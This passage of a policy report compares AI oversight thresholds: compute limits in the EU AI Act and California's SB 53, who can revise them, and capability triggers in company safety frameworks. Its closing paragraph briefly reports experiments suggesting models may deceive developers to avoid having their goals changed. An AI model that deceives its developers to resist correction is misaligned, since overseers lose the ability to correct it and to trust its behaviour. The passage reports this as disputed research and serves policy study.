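Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses in reply and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can miss capabilities gained that way. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own. Companies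 also divide text into tokens differently and use different data, so it would be hard to set one legal limit for all of them. Tracking each company's own trend is more practical, and a sudden change could prompt a regulator to review its thresholds.

### Who can change the numbers

| Trigger | Who can change it | Procedure | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | No |
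| California: 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | State legislature | New statute, informed by yearly recommendations | No |
| Fusion's place in the accelerator category | NRC for the machine, Congress for the material | NRC rule or new statute | Not since the 2024 Act |
| A company's own capability thresholds | The company | New version of its safety framework | Yes, at several companies |

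The EU's AI Act has the more flexible procedure of the two AI laws. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or reach justify it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the case, which makes an outdated threshold less harmful.

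An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department closed its call for public input in June 2026, and the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filing yet. If the department recommends a change, legislators would still have to pass a bill to make it, and they are not required to do so.

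The law also encourages the department to keep a compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, while a test of dangerous capabilities does badly on both because nobody can run it until at least part of the training is done. Outsiders would struggle to verify either result without access to the developer's records or model.

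### Capability triggers in companies' safety frameworks

Companies' own safety frameworks use a model's capabilities as triggers for stricter protections. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stricter security and misuse protections with Claude Opus 4. Its framework required them for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it hadn't established that it could.

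This kind of trigger follows the hazard more closely than a compute threshold does. A small, efficient model that could give the same help would meet the same threshold, without anyone having to update a number. Applying stricter protection when there is doubt also partly makes up for the weakness of the tests. But the company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also rewrite the threshold when a model is about to cross it.

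SB 53 combines the two approaches. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have a framework, and each company's framework sets its own capability thresholds. The company must publish any material change to the framework, so it can't relax a threshold in secret. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded one of these thresholds. The September 2025 text is less specific, requiring developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results.

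In California, an AI model that crosses a capability threshold triggers whatever precautions the company has promised. The company doesn't get a new regulator or need permission for its next step, whereas a fusion company would face both if its machine were moved into the reactor class.

Legislators could write capability triggers into law themselves, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators know enough to do so yet. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. For example, some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers dispute whether models would do this outside the laboratory. Such properties are also most likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.
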